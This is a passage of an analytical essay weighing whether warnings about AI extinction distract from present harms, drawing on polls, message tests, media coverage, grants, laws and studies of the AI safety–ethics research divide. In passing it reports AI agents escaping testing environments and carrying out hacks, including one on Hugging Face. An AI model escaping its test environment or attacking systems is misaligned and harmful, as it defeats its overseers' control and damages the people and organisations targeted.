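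The figure is accurate. In Gallup (2026), 1 per cent of people named "advancement of computers/technology" in one of seven readings up to July, and less than half a per cent did in the rest. In a longer Gallup table, the share moves between the same two values, while 25 to 30 per cent of people named the government or poor leadership. The category isn't limited to AI, so the share of people who had AI in mind may have been smaller.

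Few voters name AI as the single most important problem, but that is a demanding test, and many more consider AI important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. It ranked eleventh on a list of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy, at 84 per cent.

The low priority people give AI is a problem for the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. If hardly anyone has AI at the front of their mind, extinction has little attention to take from biased software, and both get less attention than the price of petrol. Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe have reached a similar conclusion. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers tackling such problems, notes that large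 majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. It argues that they still need to come to see the issue as extremely important.

### Which warnings move people

Message tests suggest that extinction is a less gripping subject than other worries about AI, whereas one would expect it to be more gripping if it were crowding them out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 short messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

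Jobs came top, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall. Its best result was fourth out of six, among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and his colleagues suggest it ranked low because people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

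This method measures only relative appeal, so one of the 18 messages would have come last even if all of them were persuasive. The researchers also did not check whether anyone went on to sign or write anything, and their focus groups give a reason to doubt that people would. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers also have a stake in the answer, since they work for advocacy and campaigning organisations that want to mobilise the public.

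They take extinction seriously and don't argue that it is a distraction. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A campaigner who follows their advice will spend the safety camp's money publicizing present harms.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned arguments about 11 AI harms to 3,467 people. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act and extinction was again the weakest, according to the group's own account in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. On an index that set the environment at 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction 14. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear was, which may partly explain extinction's low score, since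 the prospect of extinction mainly frightens people.

The two tests gave different results for jobs. They took place in different countries and asked different things, and Trippenbach's six themes didn't include the environment, so jobs couldn't rank below it there. The low rank of extinction is the more consistent finding. Even so, warnings that rank last against other messages may still persuade some people. In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80 per cent then said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. They reported this change themselves straight after reading, so they may have been trying to please the researcher.

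Campaigners may not have to choose between present harms and extinction. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all of them. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to OpenAI's escaped agents and the Hugging Face hack, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and a message that works in them may not work elsewhere. Still, if hearing about present harms makes the later warnings more believable, the two subjects support each other.

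### What happened in the news

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, made an early attempt to check whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He had noticed that people on both sides answered confidently without looking at any data. He looked at Google searches, social media followers, grants and policies, and also asked whether attention to climate change had distracted people from other environmental problems.

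Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after that spring's extinction warnings than before them. Grunewald then estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, controlling for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 of a standard deviation and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. But searches for Bender rose by 0.4, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.

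Grunewald called this weak evidence, because any unmeasured event that affected both kinds of search would distort the estimates. By one estimate, talk of extinction slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, which is hard to believe. Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender all gained followers suddenly around the time of the warnings or soon after, perhaps because journalists covering the warnings needed to quote people who disagreed.

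Critics have stronger evidence from 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that the summer's hacks by AI agents got few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and prediction of extinction got far more. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his post had more than 125 million views. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a "warped media environment" that elevates existential risk over better-grounded concerns. The hacks had actually happened, and they pointed to a danger that companies and governments could act on.

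That is good evidence of what journalists and readers prefer, but it isn't evidence that the hacks got less coverage than they would have if Coxon had kept quiet. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July and Coxon resigned in September, so his story can't have kept the hack off the front pages that summer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that few people follow AI closely, hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to the general public.

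Coxon may even have brought the hacks a second round of press coverage. In his thread, he called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot that had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible, and Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced the thread at length for Turkish readers. Mint's report on the resignation also mentioned the incidents in which AI models had broken out of their testing environments.

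Warnings about AI catastrophe don't reliably make headlines. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, and the earlier ones had far less effect. In July, more than 1,100 employees of these companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon, by contrast, was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months. One difference was that a senior colleague, Hubinger, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

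The comparison also leaves out most of what the AI ethics camp means by present harms. Stories about escaped agents and stories about extinction are both about AI that people can't control, and the safety camp had been eager to publicise both. A proper test would count reports of wrongful arrests, deepfakes or unfair hiring software in the weeks before and after 8 September, and compare the counts with those from a period when no such warning went viral. Coxon must have taken airtime from other stories that week, but those could as easily have been about sport as about present harms.

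### Where the money went

Grunewald's grant records offer limited evidence that talk of extinction has not reduced money for present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising Ford's annual support from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

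Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the spring's warnings, as Grunewald acknowledged. But more recent announcements don't suggest that funding collapsed later. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give the public more say over AI. It covers education and culture as well as harms, so not all of the money will go to the kind of work Gebru does.

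Money for AI safety has largely come from other donors. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's biggest private funder, invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical safety research. It is hard to argue that this money came out of Ford's budget or would otherwise have gone to research on bias. Critics can still object that safety gets too much, but that objection is about how rich people choose their causes, and it would stand even if no foundation had moved money from one camp to the other.

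Talk of extinction is more likely to displace work on present harms in public and corporate budgets, because a single ministry or company may have to choose between the two. Even there, setbacks to work on present harms can have other causes. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of research grants, including some for work on diversity and misinformation. The Trump administration's hostility to those subjects is enough to explain the cuts. In 2020, well before extinction became a mainstream topic, Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

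### Which laws have passed

Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more dramatic dangers. Grunewald uses it as the main evidence against the fear, reasonable that year, that officials would write rules for superintelligence and neglect present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

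The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days after Biden's order, is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias, misinformation and automation. They may have been right, but the summit had a limited number of sessions, and those spent on existential risk left less time for present harms.

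Legislation since then has not followed the summit's priorities. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed protections against both kinds of risk. That May he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

California offers a clearer comparison because the same legislature dealt with both kinds of risk in the same session, and a law on catastrophic risks didn't prevent one on present harms. In autumn 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and has special protections for children.

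Newsom did veto a stricter children's bill, AB 1064, objecting that its broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors using the products. Technology companies had argued much the same. *AI #138 Part 2*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a review of state filings in which two industry groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of the year. Both lobbied on SB 243 and AB 1064, among many other bills. TechNet also ran advertisements warning that AB 1064 would "slam the brakes" on innovation. The newsletter describes these sums as surprisingly small. Whether or not the spending was decisive, neither the industry's campaign nor Newsom's stated reason depended on anyone being preoccupied with extinction.

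In 2026 some of the most successful campaigns have been against data centres. Truthout reports that Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents generated more than 96,000 emails to the city council, and that New York's State Assembly passed a statewide one, though one chamber's vote doesn't make it law. Politicians have an incentive to notice, since 61 per cent of voters told Pew Research Center that they dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, while only 8 per cent said they like them for it.

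Even so, present harms might have received more legislation without the talk of extinction. In Europe, lawmakers have delayed and weakened important parts of the AI Act. But governments also neglect risks for reasons unrelated to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give pandemics as an example. A 2019 report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparing for one, which would hold back rules on AI whichever danger they addressed.

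### A verdict for each channel

Brief exposure to extinction warnings probably does not distract the public from present harms. People who read the warnings still worry about jobs and bias. Study 2 does not rule out a small effect on how serious they think those harms are, and the effect of hearing such warnings for years is untested.

Stories about extinction probably displace some media coverage of present harms from day to day, because space is limited and extinction makes a good headline. Coxon's resignation shows how much attention such a story can attract under the right conditions. It doesn't show that present harms lost coverage for long, and the hacks had already failed to hold attention before he spoke.

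The foundation grants are modest evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has reduced money for work on present harms. They come from a few large American donors, so they don't rule out losses in company or government budgets, where a hostile administration has been a more obvious threat than talk of extinction.

The claim that talk of extinction has reduced attention to present harms is weakest when applied to lawmaking. Legislators have kept passing rules about deepfakes, chatbots and data centres, and California regulated both catastrophic risk and children's chatbots within a fortnight. The critics' strongest example is still the 2023 summit, where the host government set the agenda and devoted most of it to catastrophe.

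## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics research?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers could be losing something by working apart, whether or not talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Two studies have measured the separation, one by tracing co-authorship and the other by checking how papers treat the opposite field. Both found a wide gap, but some of the headline figures make it look wider than it is.

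### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and trustworthy AI. They kept the papers that matched at least one keyword from a list of 114 for safety or a list of 102 for ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and the 9.5 per cent that matched both as mixed. They labelled authors according to the papers they had written.

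The study's main measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. For example, a network might have ten links, each joining two people who have written a paper together. Five are between safety researchers, three are between ethics researchers, and two are between the fields. Eight of the ten links stay within a field, so homophily is 80 per cent. Each field's own figure is lower because the two links between fields count against both. Safety researchers have seven links, five of them with each other (71 per cent), and ethics researchers have five, three of them with each other (60 per cent).

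The real network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Its homophily was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics.

A high homophily figure could reflect the relative sizes of the two groups rather than a preference for co-authors from the same field. If nine in ten researchers worked on safety, about 82 per cent of links would join people from the same field even if everyone chose co-authors at random. To allow for this, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels among the authors 1,000 times, keeping the network's links as they were, and recalculated homophily each time. The real figure was well above the shuffled ones, so the groups' relative sizes can't explain it.

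### The authors who publish on both subjects

Going by the study's own keywords, 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had published on both AI safety and AI ethics. This is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one subject or the other.

The description of authors as either purely safety or purely ethics can't be literally correct. Co-authors share at least one paper, so if one has written only safety papers, the other has also written a safety paper and can't be purely an ethics author. In a network of such specialists, no links would cross between the fields and homophily would be 100 per cent. The 17 per cent of links that cross must therefore involve authors who have published on both subjects. The three published percentages also fit together exactly as they do in the ten-link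 example, which has no third category for mixed authors. Presumably the researchers assigned each mixed author to the field they leaned towards.

If so, the two findings are compatible. Someone with nine safety papers and one on fairness would count as a safety researcher and would mostly write with others who lean the same way. But the two communities are not closed, since about half of the regular authors have at least some experience of both subjects.

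The method itself also raises homophily. If two people have each written two papers, including one together, half the papers used to label each person are the same. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this built-in similarity from the comparison figure but not from the real one, so some of the gap between the two comes from the method. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' labels would be a fairer test.

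On the other hand, the 51 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how many people work in both fields. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "copyright" are on the ethics list, so someone who explains how a model reaches its decisions and later writes about copyright apparently counts as working in both. The keywords also picked out many irrelevant papers, with false-positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics in a test on hand-labelled examples. The language model corrected many of these errors, and two human annotators agreed with it on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions. But it was used only to choose which papers to keep, and the keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics.

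### Are the links between the fields fragile?

Roytburg and Miller write in their study's abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the results behind this are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them.

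That is true, but it has little to do with safety and ethics, because prolific authors lie on most of the routes between any two groups in this network, even randomly chosen ones. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the same share was 86.4 per cent.

The distances between authors are better evidence of a divide. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random, a real but modest gap. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected within five steps to each other than to safety researchers.

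The fields also overlap in where they publish, mostly because ethics papers appear at the general conferences that publish safety work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, as did nearly all of the safety papers. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Ethics researchers are therefore likely to come across safety work at a conference, while safety researchers can easily avoid the ethics conferences.

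Silva also found that safety grew from 0.5 per cent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics, which was at 6 per cent. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, so safety research doesn't seem to have displaced ethics research as it grew. These figures depend on a narrow definition of safety, which leaves out much of the work on robustness and explanation that Roytburg and Miller included.

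### Four ways to treat the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used 3,555 papers to study directly whether researchers read each other's work or argue with it, which co-authorship can't show. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who distinguished decisive from accumulative existential risk.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The first score, engagement, is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. An ethics paper about training models on human feedback gets a 1 if it never discusses what safety researchers think, even though safety researchers study the same topic, and a 2 if it only cites them in passing. The second score, integration, is how far the paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that argues that a problem belongs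 to both fields gets a 3, and one that builds a joint method or proposal gets a 4.

Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and scores of 3 and 4 as high. This gives four modes of engagement:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
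| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

The total is 3,536, because 19 papers had no full text available.

Coexisting papers present both fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements. Bridging papers discuss the disagreements and try to combine the two approaches. Confrontational papers reject the other field's view of the problem. One confrontational ethics paper argues that people who fear losing control of AI assume the systems work, when many of those in use don't do what their makers promise.

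Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though the counts are only 26 and six. Safety papers are about twice as likely to be in the coexisting or bridging modes. One possible reason is that many ethics researchers believe the safety camp takes attention and money from their work. Safety researchers have less reason to attack AI ethics, and can add a paragraph on fairness without disputing anything.

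### Neglect is more common than quarrelling

Three-quarters of AI ethics papers and 60 per cent of AI safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest mention it only superficially. Fewer than one paper in 100 confronts the other field, far fewer than open letters and newspaper columns would suggest, and nearly twice as many papers bridge the two fields. If the division wastes researchers' effort, it probably does so mainly because they don't know or use each other's results.

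Not all of this disengagement is neglect, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took safety papers from many laboratories, including Google Research and Meta, and many of these papers are about ordinary engineering. The risk they recorded most often in safety papers was poor modelling choices. A paper on noisy training data has little reason to discuss AI ethics, just as a paper on fair lending has little reason to discuss rogue agents. Neither study compares safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring fields, and it may be normal for only one paper in 20 in one field to discuss the other.

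The counts for the three rare modes are also less reliable than the overall pattern. The researchers checked 272 of the model's classifications, including all 172 papers it had first put in a rare mode and 100 it had classified as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. These later figures aren't an independent check, because the model's reasons had influenced the researchers' scores and the model wasn't shown the researchers' reasons.

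A sample of 100 disengaged papers is also too small to detect rare mistakes. Even if the model had been right about all 100, it could still have been wrong about as many as 3 per cent of all disengaged papers. That would be around 100 papers, more than there are in any of the other three modes. The main finding would still hold, since more than 90 per cent of papers would remain disengaged, but the ranking of the other three modes might change.

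A bigger limitation is that both studies cover only formal papers. They leave out funding decisions, as well as social media and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the safety camp's discussion takes place. People who are polite in print may still insult each other online or advise a foundation not to fund the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of confrontation.

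### What separation costs

AI safety and AI ethics researchers work on several of the same problems, including how to give AI systems suitable values, explain what the systems are doing, test them and audit the companies that build them. Separation between the fields is most likely to do harm where one already has something the other needs.

Safety and ethics research overlap most clearly in value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on human values. In one common method from safety research, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the AI system to score well with that model. Ethics researchers ask whose preferences these are. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer to a moral question and 40 per cent prefer the other, training the system to please the majority settles the question by a vote the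 raters didn't know they were casting. Safety researchers who ignore this make a moral choice without defending it, while ethics researchers who call for respecting many different values but offer no method for doing so give engineers no way to act on it.

AI safety and AI ethics meet most often in work on moral reasoning and learning from human preferences. Around 30 per cent of bridging papers deal with the first topic and about a quarter with the second, compared with roughly 10 per cent of disengaged papers for each. The shares are similarly high among confrontational papers, some of which question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers deal with making systems robust to attack, but a fifth of disengaged papers do.

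Wasted effort is better documented in research on how AI models work internally. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two communities came to do much the same research. Language-processing researchers had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016. Around 2021, a second group moved into the area from image recognition research, under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Many of its members were newcomers worried about existential risk, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider safety community opposed publishing, in case the findings helped companies build more dangerous systems.

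As a result, the newcomers often reinvented the older group's methods. One example is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see whether its answer changes. A popular guide for newcomers credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had used it on neural networks in 2020. The newcomers also repeated old debates. The older group had learned that a badly designed test could seem to find more information in random data than in a trained model, and critics later raised similar objections to the newer methods.

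Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, so they may be inclined to notice when others fail to cite it. They also credit the newcomers with bringing energy, money and students to the subject. The two groups have since grown closer, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes their clash as leading to a productive exchange of methods. The older group studied language processing rather than AI ethics, so this history doesn't show how much harm the safety–ethics divide does. But it does show how researchers can waste effort without any hostility, by publishing where the other group doesn't look.

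Separation can also hurt people outside research. Developers use filters to stop AI systems producing abusive language, and train the systems to avoid it. Silva lists studies from 2020 to 2025 which found that such measures harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse will block harmless messages from people who speak it. All of these studies present this as an ethics problem, although the measures that cause it are meant to make AI safer. Only three of the 254 race-focused papers in the dataset describe racial harm as a safety problem.

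Safety researchers could have seen these findings, because several of the studies appeared at the large conferences they attend. Silva doesn't examine whether developers ignored the findings. But a safety team that considers dialect bias another field's subject is less likely to test for it before releasing a filter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields jointly study how one kind of safeguard affects another and who is harmed when they conflict.

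Auditing is a more promising area, because each field has tools the other could use. Ethics researchers have developed tests for bias and standard documents that describe a model and the data behind it. Safety researchers have borrowed the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, from other kinds of engineering. An auditor would want all of these, but oversight is rarely a shared topic in the papers that bridge the fields. Independent audits, incident reporting and related questions come up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side but only one of the 21 from the ethics side.

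AI safety and AI ethics research may be converging on their own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over time, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers more than ethics papers have moved towards safety papers. They caution that the growing similarity may partly reflect researchers using the same AI tools to write.

### Should the fields merge?

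Roytburg and Miller want a single, coherent discipline. They propose conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, and shared benchmarks that a model could pass only by both resisting misuse and treating different groups fairly. Such a benchmark would stop developers from improving one quality while quietly sacrificing the other. But sometimes developers can't have both, and the benchmark wouldn't show them how much of one to give up. One paper in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection proves that making a system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone.

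Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also favour more bridging, but they recommend it for particular problems and don't propose merging the fields. They think some disagreements reflect real differences in values that a healthy field should preserve. If researchers treat every dispute as a misunderstanding, they may end up with what they call "false consensus", in which both sides agree to the same vague principles and nobody states the objections. Some of the fields' goals may also be incompatible. If one side wants companies to keep powerful models closed to prevent misuse, and the other wants them released so that a few companies don't control the technology, a compromise could give each side too little to achieve its aim.

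Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also worry that bridging the two fields could weaken AI regulation, and accept that confrontation or working apart may sometimes be more useful. For example, ethics researchers confronted the safety camp by objecting that many AI systems don't work, a valid point that a paper written to please both sides might have left out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open when confrontation is more useful than cooperation, because their data show how often each happens but not what either achieves.

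## When does disagreement help a research field?

Philosophers of science have spent decades studying a more general form of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's open question, which is when a field does better because its members disagree. They mostly use simple models in which imaginary researchers choose what to work on and learn from each other's results. The models leave out money, politics and personal dislike, so they can't settle whether the AI dispute is worth having, but they help identify what would have to be true for it to be useful.

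### Splitting the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks whether a community of entirely reasonable scientists could make bad collective decisions. He imagines eighteenth-century chemists choosing between two theories. At first the evidence favours the old theory by 51 to 49, and after one experiment it favours the new one by the same margin. If every chemist backs the better-supported theory, they all switch at once. Kitcher calls such a community badly run, because nobody is left to see whether the old theory can recover.

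In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to prove that no force could be large enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Du Toit's choice may have been irrational by the standards of the time, but Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten researchers want to solve a problem. If n of them pursue approach A, it succeeds with probability 0.8n/(n + 2), and if n of them pursue approach B, it succeeds with probability 0.5n/(n + 2). Each extra person helps, but less than the one before, and the chance of success always stays below 80 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. The two approaches succeed or fail independently.

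| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| 9 | 1 | 65% | 17% | 71% |
| 7 | 3 | 62% | 30% | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 57% | 36% | 72% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 42% | 42% |

The best split puts seven researchers on A and three on B. A then fails 38 per cent of the time and B fails 70 per cent of the time, so at least one succeeds about 74 per cent of the time. But a researcher who picks the likelier approach will always pick A. Working alone, she would have a 27 per cent chance of success with A and 17 per cent with B. If the other nine are already on A, she can join a team with a 67 per cent chance or start one with a 17 per cent chance. All ten reason the same way, so they all work on A and the group's chance of success is 67 per cent.

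Kitcher argues that vanity and greed can help. Suppose each approach that works brings a prize, and everyone who pursued it is equally likely to win. With all ten people on A, each has a below 7 per cent chance of a prize. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 17 per cent chance, so somebody moves. People stop moving when there are exactly seven on A and three on B, because nobody can then gain by switching. Prizes don't always work this well. In a large field, one person who switches may achieve nothing on an approach that needs many people, so nobody switches unless the head of a laboratory takes a whole team along.

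The ten researchers in the example agree, correctly, that A is more promising, and the group benefits because three of them work on B anyway. Disagreement would help here only because people who believe in B would work on it without a prize. The gain also depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. If B could succeed only in cases where A succeeded too, moving three people to B would reduce the group's chance of success from 67 per cent to 62.

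### Why sharing less can help

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman finds another way to stop a group from settling too early. He starts with four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

The new treatment is better, but the two people who try it have bad luck. Each gets a result that had a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the new treatment was better and a 60 per cent chance if it was worse. After all four people have seen both results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. These are all below 50, so everyone now uses the old treatment. Using it reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

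This run of bad luck happens 16 per cent of the time. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to 56 per cent, and she would have kept testing.

Zollman then simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of their two neighbours. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. A wheel is a cycle with one member connected to everyone. Over 10,000 runs of each, the cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman found the same trade-off when he tried every possible network of up to six people. With fewer links, a misleading result reaches fewer people, and someone who hasn't seen it keeps testing.

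Stubbornness can have the same effect, because a researcher with a strong initial opinion won't abandon it after a few bad results. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews later models in which even confirmation bias helps a group. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many such mechanisms work by keeping several possible solutions under consideration while the group decides. The diversity has to be temporary, though. If people are stubborn and see few results, they may go on disagreeing indefinitely.

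Stomach ulcers are the usual real-life example. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer found no bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, but he used a stain that doesn't show the relevant kind well. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it decades later and won a Nobel prize in 2005. If Palmer's study had been less influential, more researchers might have kept looking, although scholars dispute whether it caused them to stop.

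*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with different settings and found that small changes can remove the benefit of sharing less. Zollman had given the two options almost identical success rates, 50 and 50.1 per cent. In groups of ten who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 51 per cent, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

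Larger groups also had little to gain from sparser communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option 99.12 per cent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The cycle always found it, an improvement of less than one percentage point, but took 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and her colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when a few researchers with little data are comparing options that are hard to tell apart. Even then, they think it is better for researchers to keep testing both options when one looks worse, or to insist on more data before they settle on one. Researchers can do either while still seeing each other's results.

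Zollman's 2025 review accepts that diversity matters little when a problem is easy. It also cites several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions to a puzzle sometimes did better when their members could see less of each other's attempts.

### When distrust takes over

The researchers in Zollman's simulations may see few results, but they believe the ones they see. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) instead models researchers who see every result but trust a result less the further its author's opinion is from their own.

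Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a new treatment is better than the old one, and another thinks the chance is 30 per cent. The first tries it and gets an encouraging result. In O'Connor and Weatherall's illustration, her estimate rises to 88 per cent, while the sceptic, who only partly trusts her result, moves to 45. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the sceptic will trust her next result even less. If the gap gets wide enough, he ignores her completely. He also uses only the old treatment, so he never produces evidence that could correct him.

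Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the simulations ended in permanent polarisation, 40 per cent in agreement on the truth, and 10 per cent in agreement on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the figures depend on the settings.

Their more useful finding is that a group always agrees eventually if everyone gives at least a little weight to everyone else's evidence, though it takes two or three times as long as it would with full trust. Polarisation becomes permanent only when some people are so far apart that they disregard each other entirely. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also found that discounting other people's evidence makes a group take longer to reach the truth.

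O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind the dispute over how to treat Lyme disease. Allen Steere, the doctor who identified the disease in the 1970s, was getting death threats from Lyme patients by the 1990s. He had argued that doctors were diagnosing it too readily and prescribing harmful courses of antibiotics. Many patients, and the doctors who treat them, believe that the infection can persist for years and needs long treatment. Most physicians attribute the lingering symptoms to earlier damage or to other illnesses. They cite randomised trials in which long courses of antibiotics didn't help, while their opponents cite studies in which monkeys still tested positive after intensive treatment.

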